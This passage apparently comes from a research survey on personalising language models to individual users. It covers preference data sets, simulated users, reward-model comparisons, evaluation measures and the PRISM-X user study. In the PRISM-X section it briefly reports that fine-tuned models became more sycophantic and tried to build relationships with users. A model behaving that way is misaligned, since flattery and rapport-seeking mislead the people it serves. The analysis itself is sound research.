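The P-SOUPS figures below come mainly from Dong and colleagues, and the PRISM and Community Alignment figures mainly from Zhang and colleagues. The other figures come mainly from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) and *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces AlignX.

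| Data set | Users | Source of the preferences | Size | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | six simulated users | a model wrote answers to fit opposing preferences | 53,000 examples | whether a method can follow strong, opposing preferences |
| TL;DR by annotator | paid annotators with worker IDs | choices between two summaries of a post | 40 people with at least 50 choices each in one recent selection | real differences between people on a narrow task |
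| PersonalLLM | any number of simulated users | weighted mixtures of ten reward models | 10,402 prompts with eight answers each | learning from many users and adapting to new ones |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | ratings of several models' answers in each person's own conversations | 27,172 comparisons, with a median of 19 per person | personal fit for varied people, with little data on each |
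| AlignX | composites assembled from Reddit replies | a model's labels on 90 dimensions | 1.3 million examples | inferring a preference from consistent evidence |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | choices among four deliberately varied answers | 233,319 comparisons, with a median of 67 per person | disagreement over the same prompt, and personal fit with more data |

P-SOUPS varies the expertise, informativeness and style of the answers. Its users have opposite preferences, so it is easy to see whether a method adapts to the user at all, but the results provide little evidence of how it handles ordinary disagreements.

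PRISM covers value-laden topics and includes a survey of each person's stated preferences. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public data set that combines such a survey with numerical scores from the same person for several answers to one prompt. However, only one person judged each prompt, so researchers can't measure how much people disagree about the same pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues found PRISM's answers too similar for standard methods to learn some common differences in values.

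Community Alignment, which Meta built to address this weakness, has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written explanation of the choice. A choice among four answers can supply three preference pairs, but these pairs are not independent evidence about the user.

The "users" in AlignX are invented, not known individuals. Li and colleagues paired contrasting Reddit replies to the same post and labelled one as preferred. They then found other people's replies that showed the same preference on at least one of the 90 dimensions, and combined up to 16 of them into a user history. They also made a second kind of profile by having a language model compare the two replies and describe someone who would prefer the chosen one. On the AlignX test set, their best model ranked 91% of pairs correctly when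 given these descriptions, but about 60% when given a history. The 91% may be partly due to descriptions that reveal which reply was chosen, and neither figure measures how well the model predicts a real person's preferences.

Work from 2026 adds smaller options. *PerSPL* extracts 38 active users from Chatbot Arena data, although *PEARL* describes that data as having no persistent user IDs, so the two papers may use different releases. *Personalized RewardBench* builds pairs around written criteria for what each user wants from an answer.

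### Simulated users and real choices

Simulated users allow controlled experiments because researchers can create thousands of them, know each one's true preferences, and vary how much the users disagree. In PersonalLLM, each user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of ten reward models' scores. A parameter called α controls the weights. A very small α puts almost all of a user's weight on one reward model, while a large α makes the users alike.

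Zollo and colleagues compared these users with a common alternative, in which a model receives a description of a person and predicts what that person would prefer. The most popular answer won a majority of the described people for about 90% of prompts, but a majority of PersonalLLM's users for only about half, so PersonalLLM's users disagree much more. On a set of opinion questions, the simulated population also matched the American public's answers more closely than any language model in an earlier study, scoring 0.839 out of 1.

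A realistic mix of opinions across a population doesn't show that any single simulated user behaves like a person. Zollo and colleagues present their simulated users as a way to test methods, and don't claim that these users closely imitate people. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike people.

Simulated users can be less varied than their number suggests. *PAFO* (2026) assigns 500 users in one data set to just five types of preference. Some experiments with PersonalLLM create 2,000 users with α at 0.001, so nearly all of them closely match one of the ten reward models. Half of these users are treated as new, but each has many near-twins among the training users. In two data sets made from UltraFeedback ratings, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on new prompts but uses the same two or four types of preference as in training.

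Eldagla and colleagues' method gives all users a shared reward and adds a personal correction for each one. On simulated users with planted preferences, a user's own reward predicted 40 percentage points more of their choices than another user's reward did. On real data from PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was approximately zero.

The Community Alignment experiment used 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The shared reward was 3 points more accurate than the reward model it started from. Removing the personal corrections changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, and the corrections did not help even the annotators with the most data. Adapting the model to 60 new users with 5 to 50 pairs each never beat using the shared reward for everyone, and with 5 pairs it was 1.2 points worse.

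When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences for two groups in PRISM's own answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of pairs per person, so too little data is not the whole explanation. But the planted signal was strong, at half the typical difference between two answers in the model's internal representation. The original data could still contain preferences that are weaker or that this representation does not capture. Both experiments with real choices also relied on one reward model with 8 billion parameters.

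Simulated users are therefore a good first test, because a method that fails on clear, consistent preferences is unlikely to work for real people. But success with simulated users is weak evidence that a method benefits real ones, so claiming that benefit requires data from real people, such as Community Alignment or PRISM.

### Eight methods on three data sets

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting preferences on P-SOUPS, TL;DR and PersonalLLM. Their TL;DR data covers the five annotators who made the most choices, and their PersonalLLM data treats each of eight reward models as a user.

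| Data set | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |

P-SOUPS leaves the most room for personalisation. If all five TL;DR annotators judged every pair, these figures imply that the majority's choice matches about 85% of individual choices. With 90% consistency, perfect personalisation could add only about 5 points. PersonalLLM has one clear minority user, who agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs.

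Most of the methods use Llama 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted correctly when trained on the largest amount of data.

| Method | Use of each user's choices | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | none | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Pooled reward model | trains one model on everyone's choices | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Separate reward models | trains one model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
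| Conditional reward model | adds a user ID to the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Personalised reward model | learns a vector for each user along with shared preferences | 88 | 68 | 86 |
| Variational preference learning | compresses a user's choices into a hidden variable | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation | trains a small network to predict choices from a few examples | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| Retrieval | puts the user's three most relevant pairs in the prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |

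Two of the eight, the existing and pooled reward models, are baselines without personalisation. All the figures are for predictions about existing answers. Dong and colleagues did not use these models to generate answers, so the results do not show that users would prefer a personalised policy.

The study's headline gap of up to 36% matches the difference on P-SOUPS between the personalised reward model (86%) and the conditional one (50%). Retrieval scored slightly below 50%. On TL;DR, the personalised reward model was only 3 points ahead of the existing reward model, which had no training on these users. The pooled model scored 64%, far below the 85% that following the majority would give, so on TL;DR it lost many more points by failing to predict shared preferences than by ignoring personal ones.

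Sharing information between users raised accuracy by up to 6 points over separate reward models. This gain depends on having enough data. With 1,000 training examples from P-SOUPS, the separate models scored 74%, while the personalised reward model scored 55%.

Sharing also did not help everyone equally. For PersonalLLM's minority user, the pooled model predicted 35% of choices correctly, the personalised reward model 57% and a separate model 71%. Group preference optimisation reached 81% for this user but fell below 50% for two others. Variational preference learning had exactly the same score as the pooled model for each of the eight users, so either it had learned to ignore the user or the table repeats a row by mistake.

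Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. Group preference optimisation predicted 83% of their choices with 30 pairs and 85% with 100 or 300. A separate model trained on the user's full data set also reached 85%. Using the reward model of the most similar training user gave 73% to 75%, compared with 74% for the pooled model. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%. PersonalLLM probably makes adaptation easier than it would be with real people, because it builds all its users from the same few reward models.

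### The personalisation tax

A reward model that adapts to one person may become worse at recognising safe or correct answers. Dong and colleagues call this a personalisation tax. They measured it by fine-tuning a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a test in which the better answer is known, and then repeating the test. They report declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning.

| Reward model after training on P-SOUPS | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
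|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Conditional model | 70% | 54% | 74% |

The separate models lost 20 points in ordinary chat, 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. The pooled model, which is not personalised, lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning, so personalisation can't be the main cause of the losses. Training one model on contradictory choices may be more damaging than training several on consistent ones. On TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing in safety or reasoning, and on PersonalLLM they lost 4 points in safety and 1 in reasoning. The pooled model lost more on both data sets.

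These models were also less well adapted than those in the main comparison, with the separate models predicting only 66% of choices on P-SOUPS. The detailed results leave out the personalised reward model, the most accurate method. RewardBench scores a reward model's judgements, so a decline is only a warning about policies trained with that model. Measuring unsafe answers requires the side-effect tests in the previous section, which are run on the trained policy.

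### User diversity and what can be learned

Differences between users may also make preferences easier to learn. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a setting in which every answer has features, such as warmth or detail, that the learner must discover. All users share these features but give them different weights:

reward for user u = sum over features of (u's weight × the feature's value in the answer)

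Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights together to cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. Anna and Ben weigh warmth differently, so their choices help a learner recognise it. If no user gives humour any weight, the learner cannot learn to recognise it from their choices, however many there are.

When the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has a limited total loss, however long it runs. The loss is the reward that users miss when the learner ranks the wrong answer first. When the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst-case total loss that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A simpler test is whether the users' weights vary enough to span all the features. Passing this test guarantees that the condition holds, but the condition can also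 hold when the test fails. Five types of user can span at most five features, even if a data set contains 500 copies of them.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users, and the learner knows who made each choice.
- The reward has the form above, and the learner's class of models includes the true one.
- Choices follow a logit model, which for pairs is the same as Bradley-Terry.
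- Each user's best answer beats all the others by at least a fixed margin.

Near-ties between good answers violate the last assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover people who join later, which is the harder problem in practice.

For data collected in advance from the starting model, Kang proves that the expected loss falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The abstract presents user diversity as the condition for this result too, but the theorem as stated requires only the margin and some technical conditions, so it is unclear how much diversity adds here.

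The evidence comes from simulated choices that follow the assumed model. In the main simulation, with ten users and ten features, the total loss levelled off in each of three runs of 400,000 rounds. Kang had checked that these users were diverse, but did not compare them with users who were not. Nobody can observe real users' weights directly, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether PRISM or Community Alignment contains enough diversity.

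## Measuring whether answers suit a particular user

An evaluator who has choices from known users can use four measures of whether a method suits each user. One is personal reward-model accuracy, the share of a user's held-out preference pairs in which that user's reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It measures how well the reward model predicts choices between existing answers, but not what the policy will write.

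Policy accuracy, which Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, introduced, applies the same test to the rule that picks tokens during reward-guided decoding. Added up over a complete answer, the rule is:

score = sum over tokens of [ log π(token) + λ × r_u(token) ]

π(token) is the policy's probability for the token, r_u(token) is the reward for user u if the answer continues with it, and λ is the weight of the reward. Suppose that Anna's reward model gives the warm answer A a total of 1.0 and the blunt answer B a total of 0.4, so it ranks them correctly. If the policy's log probabilities for the two answers are −60 and −52 and λ is 1, the totals are −59.0 for A and −51.6 for B, and the rule ranks them the wrong way round. The reward would change the order only if λ were above 13.

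Another measure is how closely the policy's text matches the user's own version. ROUGE-1 does this by counting shared words. Suppose a researcher called a paper "Why personal reward models fail" and the policy suggests "Evaluating personal reward models". Three of the policy's four words match, as do three of the researcher's five, and the harmonic mean of these shares is 67%. "When individual scores mislead" means much the same as the researcher's title but scores zero because the two share no words.

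The most direct measure is to have the user judge new answers without knowing which method produced them. The evaluator should also show the user some answers personalised for someone else. Suppose Anna prefers answers personalised for her to general ones 60% of the time, and prefers answers personalised for another user, Ben, to general ones just as often. The method has then improved its answers for everyone but has not fitted them to Anna.

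### Reporting differences between users

An average can rise while some users get worse results. If a method raises accuracy by 10 points for 70% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the mean rises by 4 points. *PAFO* examined three personalised reward-modelling methods on one data set and found that all three were substantially less accurate for minority preference styles than for majority ones.

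Evaluators should report the spread across users and the result for the worst-served group alongside the mean. The mean should count every user equally, or the people with the most data will dominate it. It also helps to report the share of users for whom the personalised method beats a shared model.

With few test pairs per user, some of the spread in accuracy across users is due to chance. If a method is 70% accurate for everyone and each user has 15 test pairs, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the worst of 100 users will probably score around 40%. To estimate the real spread, the evaluator can subtract the variance expected from chance from the observed variance. An observed standard deviation of 15 points would imply a real one of about 9. The evaluator should define the worst-served group in advance or from separate data, for example as users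 who often disagreed with the majority in training, because picking the lowest scores afterwards mostly finds unlucky users.

### From reward models to generated answers

Rezk and colleagues tested whether better personal reward models lead to better personalised answers, using separate training users and new users.

| Data set | Training users | New users | Pairs per new user | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
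| TL;DR | 10 | 31 | 100 | SmolLM2, 135M to 1.7B |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 on average | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 126 | 49.2 on average | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |

The personalised methods include LoRe and its variant LoRe-Alt, which alternates between training the shared reward functions and the users' weights. PReF uses collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from people who made similar choices. PAL and variational preference learning (VPL) also share information between users. MPU and MPU-Avg are simple baselines that train a small network for each user. P-DPO, a personalised version of DPO, trains the policy directly.

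For comparison, Rezk and colleagues trained three non-personalised reward models. Global RM and Global RM-v2 were trained on all users' choices, and GenARM was designed to score individual tokens. They also tested the unaligned policy and in-context personalisation with either random or retrieved examples.

On TL;DR, LoRe's reward model was 82.6% accurate, and its policy accuracy was about 81% at every model size. MPU-Avg's reward model was nearly as accurate, at 77.8%, but its policy accuracy was 53%, below the unaligned policy's 62% to 65%. PAL had the most accurate reward model, at 87.0%, but it can't guide decoding.

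Across methods, the Kendall rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. This correlation is the share of method pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At 0.31, the measures agree on about 66% of pairs, and at 0.08, on about 54%.

These correlations are imprecise because only eight methods have both scores. With so few, a Kendall correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant. The published averages also give somewhat different correlations (0.21, −0.14 and −0.14), perhaps because Rezk and colleagues counted repeated training runs separately. Both sets of correlations are a poor basis for choosing a method by its reward-model accuracy, but neither rules out a moderate relationship.

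Some of the apparent harm from guidance, compared with the unaligned policy, may also be an effect of length. As published, the formula for guided decoding adds up log probabilities, which favours short answers, while the formulas for the unaligned policy and in-context examples divide by length.

On PRISM, Global RM predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, more than any personalised reward model. This test used only one pair per user, so the margin of error is about 7 points. On the full test set, Global RM's accuracy was 64.5%, and it led the best personalised method, PReF, by 1.8 points instead of 3.6. The correlation between reward-model and policy accuracy was 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues say that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward model was less accurate than Global RM, but in their detailed results VPL leads by 1 or 2 points with the two smaller policies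 and trails slightly with the two larger ones.

### Generated titles and circular evaluation

Pref-LaMP has the policy write a title for a research paper from its abstract, then compares it with the title the researcher published. The table shows the main results for the 7B policy. The last column is the share of each method's titles that its own reward model scored higher than the unaligned policy's titles.

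| Method | Personalised? | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned policy | no | – | – | 45.46 | – |
| GenARM | no | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.17 | 99.8% |
| Global RM | no | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
| Global RM-v2 | no | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.91 | 84.4% |
| LoRe | yes | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| LoRe-Alt | yes | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.07 | 96.3% |
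| VPL | yes | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.57 | 48.4% |
| Random in-context examples | yes | – | 74.7% | 47.42 | – |
| Retrieved in-context examples | yes | – | – | 48.90 | – |

GenARM almost always improved on the unaligned policy when judged by its own reward model, but its ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower than the unaligned policy's. Global RM and LoRe produced titles that scored equally well on ROUGE-1, although their reward models' accuracies differed by 19 points. Across all four policy sizes, ROUGE-1 had Kendall correlations between −0.19 and −0.02 with reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy and the methods' own win rates.

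The win rates in the last column are circular because each reward model steers the policy towards text that it scores highly and is then used to score the result. Even a reward model with no information about the user would produce a high win rate. Suppose that it gives every answer a random but fixed score, and that best-of-16 sampling picks the answer with the highest score. By these scores, the chosen answer would beat a separate answer from the unaligned policy 16 times out of 17 (94%), but a user would prefer it only half the time.

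A win rate by the method's own reward model is still useful for checking whether the guidance raises that model's scores. VPL's 48.4% means that adding its reward did not produce titles that VPL scored higher. The evaluator needs a judge that had no part in producing the titles to learn whether they improved. Accuracy on held-out pairs avoids the circularity because the reward model did not generate those answers.

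Some of the averages in the table come from unstable training. The standard deviation of ROUGE-1 across runs was 8 points for LoRe-Alt and 14 for VPL, so a few failed runs may explain their low scores. P-DPO has identical results at all four policy sizes, which suggests a copying error, so its score can't be compared with those of the 7B methods.

### What Pref-LaMP measures

Pref-LaMP uses text by real authors, but its preference pairs are a doubtful test of personal taste. Each rejected title belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can rank many pairs correctly just by how well each title fits the topic. This would explain why Global RM, which uses no information about the author, reached 85% and no personalised model did better. Rezk and colleagues first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could identify these by their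 style.

The low correlation between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 is therefore less surprising. The unaligned policy can already write a title on the right topic from the abstract, so a reward for matching the topic adds little. A harder test would be to predict which of two human-written titles for the same paper its author prefers.

ROUGE-1 also compares each generated title with only the published one, although the author might have been happy with several others. Co-authors or journal conventions may have shaped the published title too. If both titles have ten words, each additional matching word adds 10 points, so the 3.4-point gain from retrieved examples amounts to one more matching word in about every three titles. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meaning, and the score was again higher with retrieved examples, at 72.20 against 70.20.

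That gain may come from something other than learning an author's style. Researchers often write several papers on one subject, so a retrieved title may contain a technical term that also belongs in the new title. The examples also show the policy what academic titles look like. A baseline that puts another researcher's titles on similar subjects in the prompt would separate these effects from personal style, but the study lists no such baseline.

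The experiment is strong evidence against judging a method by its own reward model, and it shows that accurate ranking doesn't guarantee good generation. It is weaker evidence against personal reward models in general, because all the guided results come from reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model scores unfinished text. The reward models used on PRISM and Pref-LaMP were also small, with only 0.5 billion parameters.

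### Personalized RewardBench and best-of-N sampling

*Personalized RewardBench*, published four months later, reports that its scores do predict the quality of generated answers. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a rubric of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to follow the rubric and another meant to avoid it. Human annotators rated how well the answers followed the rubric, giving the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the second between 1.4 and 1.5.

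The annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general quality. Helpfulness averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers and 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Reward models can use this difference, and in the main test the best ranked up to 76% of pairs correctly even without the user's profile. With the rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99%, so a judge model can tell the answers apart when it is given what the user asked for.

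The study tested the link with generation by using six general reward models to steer Qwen2.5 0.5B, first with best-of-16 sampling and then with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged each answer against the user's rubric.

| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank with best-of-16 | Rank with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
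| Skywork V2 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark correctly picked out the best reward model, but InternLM2 1.8B, which it ranked last, came second in both tests of generation. The Spearman rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two older personalised benchmarks. With six models, a correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be significant. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so a single model can change the conclusion. The study's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy don't remove the uncertainty from having only six models.

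The PPO results are also unstable. Training had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies scored lower than the starting model. The policy trained with Skywork V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society.

The benchmark's results convert to Kendall correlations of 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO. Rezk and colleagues reported correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, and called the relationship weak. For those data sets, the two studies therefore differ more in how they describe their correlations than in the values they report.

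| | Rezk and colleagues | *Personalized RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | personalised and shared | general, without user profiles |
| Use of the reward | scores each possible next token | scores complete answers |
| Rejected answers | on Pref-LaMP, titles of other papers | answers written to ignore the user's rubric |
| Test of quality | on Pref-LaMP, overlap with the author's title | a model's judgement against the user's rubric |

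Two differences in design may explain the near-zero correlations on Pref-LaMP. First, best-of-N sampling and PPO use scores for complete answers, which reward models are trained to score, whereas reward-guided decoding uses scores for fragments. Second, *Personalized RewardBench* uses the same rubric to define the preferred answers and to judge the quality of new ones, so a reward model that gives higher scores to answers that cover points in the rubric will do well on both. On Pref-LaMP, a reward model can rank pairs by topic, which helps little in writing a title closer to the author's.

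The rubric judge agreed with human annotators on which answer was better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. Each pair contains one answer that follows the rubric and one that ignores it, so these pairs are easier to judge than two mediocre answers from a 0.5B policy. A study could settle more of the disagreement by using the same personalised reward models for both guided decoding and best-of-N sampling, then asking the users to compare the answers.

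### Rankings from individual Arena users

Users may also disagree about which model is best. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate model ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, these rankings had a correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking when calculated with Elo ratings, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

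Much of this disagreement could be noise. The users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and the data cover 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. Suppose that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With six votes per model, the observed win rates have a random error of about 20 points. Even a user with exactly the same preferences as the crowd would then have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall ranking:

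expected correlation = 15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the expected correlation is about 0.43, the same as the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found with Elo. Their 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.48 shows how precisely they measured the average over users, but it doesn't correct for the noise in each user's ranking, which lowers every correlation.

The gap between the Elo correlation of 0.43 and the Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is more likely to come from the calculation than from users' tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up personal differences that Elo smooths away, but both methods used the same votes. The Elo result implies that users share some of the crowd's preferences, and if they do, noise alone should not reduce the correlation almost to zero. With so few votes, Bradley-Terry can give extreme scores. A model that won both its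 comparisons gets an infinite score unless the researcher limits it, while Elo moves each model only a little from a common starting value.

A split-half check would show how reliable the individual rankings are. The researcher randomly divides each user's votes into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. If r is the average correlation between halves, the reliability of a ranking from all the votes is:

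reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what that correlation would be without noise in the users' rankings. If r were 0.10, the reliability would be 0.18, and an Elo correlation of 0.43 would be consistent with every user sharing the crowd's ranking. If r were 0.60, the corrected correlation would be only 0.50, which would be good evidence of lasting differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues do not report this check in their main results.

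Even reliable differences between users' rankings of models might come from what people ask rather than what they like. A programmer and a novelist could rank models differently even if they would prefer the same answer to any given prompt. Gârbacea and colleagues found that users' topics and writing styles helped to predict their rankings, reducing the average error for Elo by 35% compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. However, they measured this on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design based on its results for those same users.

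### Models that judge in a user's place

Asking users to judge every new answer is slow, so researchers often give a model a description of the user and ask which answer that person would prefer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tries to simulate individual evaluators from their past judgements, points out that a judge can match the consensus without matching any one person.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 each person's profile and compared its judgements with that person's own choices. GPT-4 agreed with 73% of choices on PRISM and 64% of answers to an opinion survey. Counting only the cases where it reported at least 80% certainty raised agreement to 90% on PRISM and 80% on the survey, but left only about 12% and 16% of the cases, respectively.

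The 73% agreement on PRISM is also weak evidence of personalisation. GPT-4 still reached 73% overall when it received only the least informative part of each profile, so almost all of its agreement must have come from judging which answer was generally better. On the opinion survey, the full profile raised agreement from 59% to 63%. In a sample of 300 survey answers, groups of three people who read the profiles did about as well as GPT-4 (63% against 62%). The information in the profiles seems to limit agreement on the survey more than the choice of judge does.

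Some tests check whether an answer follows a preference that the user has stated or implied, which is easier to assess. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, in which a user might say they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. A general answer would probably recommend jazz clubs. The test has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, each in three forms, with unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. Claude 3 Sonnet checks whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one or fails to help. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of these evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%.

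In PrefEval's tests, most models followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. These models are now old, but the results illustrate how PrefEval measures whether a model remembers and uses a preference, which matters if someone avoids a food. When two answers both respect the preference, PrefEval doesn't show which one the user would like better.

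In *PREF*, Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built a judge that lists what any good answer to the question should contain, reorders and extends the list to fit the user's preferences, and then scores each answer against the revised list. On 200 multiple-choice questions from PrefEval, the judge picked the right answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the underlying model. Three of the four underlying models scored 92% to 97% with PREF, compared with 84% to 91% in earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues that used a simple reminder.

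The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because PREF receives the preference as a separate input, while the models in PrefEval have to find it in a conversation. Removing the step that adapts the list barely changed Llama 3 70B's accuracy, probably because the scoring step still receives the preference. Fu and colleagues say their judge closely matches human judgements, but they compared it with PrefEval's answer key and written explanations, and no user rated the answers.

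Agreement with outside annotators has a similar weakness. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of 419 comparisons. The annotators were nine computer science students who had read the users' profiles, so they and the judge could share a mistaken idea of what a user wanted.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found much less agreement. They extracted facts about users from real conversations, selected those relevant to a new prompt, and had models write personalised answers. People judged 54.6% of these answers no better than general ones, while model judges widely rated them better. Many errors began with the extracted facts. One model concluded that a user was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Recruited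 annotators checked these facts instead of the original users, so they may have missed details that mattered to those users.

Even with detailed information about a real user, a model may not be able to judge which answers suit that user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked people to rate research reports personalised for them, then gave four model judges the same papers and other material that the users had seen and had them predict which outputs each user liked. None of the judges did better than always predicting "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time because the test included two outputs that a user liked for every one that the user disliked.

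Evaluators need to test a model judge that uses user profiles on choices that the users themselves made. They should compare its accuracy with that of the same judge without a profile, and with how often users make the same choice when asked again. If the profile does not improve accuracy, the judge is measuring general quality.

### A test with the original users

In *PRISM-X*, the largest direct test of personalised answers, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had supplied preferences for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: Llama 3.1 8B with no extra training, a copy trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, a copy trained with P-DPO to adapt to each person, and a model with a description of the person in its prompt.

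The participants first chose among the four models' answers to the same opening message, before the conversations diverged. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes and ranked and rated them. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing that was not in the original data. They answered separate questions about which model they preferred and which seemed most personalised, so that a model that only appeared to know the user would not be counted as giving better answers.

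People preferred both fine-tuned models to the untrained model and to the one with a description in its prompt, but training on each person's own choices was only marginally better than training on everyone's. Comparing the personalised model only with the untrained one would have made personalisation seem responsible for an improvement that came mostly from the pooled data.

The two-year gap may have hidden some benefit, because the participants' preferences could have changed. The fine-tuned models also became wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. People favoured these behaviours in short conversations, so evaluations based on users' own judgements still need the side-effect checks described earlier.

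Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones, so they may be adequate for a first comparison of methods. However, they predicted people's individual choices much less reliably than people repeated their own choices. They also chose different topics, varied less from one another and were more influenced by the position of an answer. Matching human results on average is therefore not evidence that a simulated user will make the same choices as the person it simulates.

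### Baselines for personalised methods

Every study of a personalised method needs three baselines, run on the same users and prompts.

| Baseline | What to keep the same | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | starting model and decoding settings | the complete method improves the answers |
| One shared reward model | training pairs, model size and the way the reward steers the policy | knowing who made each choice helps |
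| In-context examples | the user's choices that the method learns from | the method uses those choices better than a prompt does |

The shared reward model is an easy baseline to leave out, but on PRISM it beat every personalised reward model that Rezk and colleagues tested. For methods without a separate reward model, such as P-DPO, the equivalent baseline is ordinary DPO on the pooled preference pairs, as in *PRISM-X*.

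A baseline that uses in-context examples should include a version that retrieves the user's most relevant choices, although examples make every prompt longer. The prompts in *PRISM-X* contained demographic details or a written summary of the person, so their poor results don't show how well actual examples would work with real users. The baseline also has to use the same policy size as the claim being tested. On Pref-LaMP, retrieved examples raised ROUGE-1 from 44.86 to 46.82 with the 3B policy but lowered it slightly, from 40.32 to 39.95, with the 0.5B policy.

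## Measuring the cost of training

Both Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most variants of DPO perform about as well as DPO itself, so developers may choose between them based on cost. Researchers measure the cost of training in at least six ways, most of which involve GPUs, the processors that do the calculations.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | additions and multiplications | time spent moving data or waiting |
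| GPU-hours | number of GPUs × hours in use | differences between types of GPU |
| Elapsed time | hours from start to finish | the number of GPUs |
| Peak memory | the most memory in use at any moment | how long the run lasts |
| Energy | electricity for the GPUs and their cooling | the manufacture of the hardware |
| Money | what the developer pays | how prices differ elsewhere |

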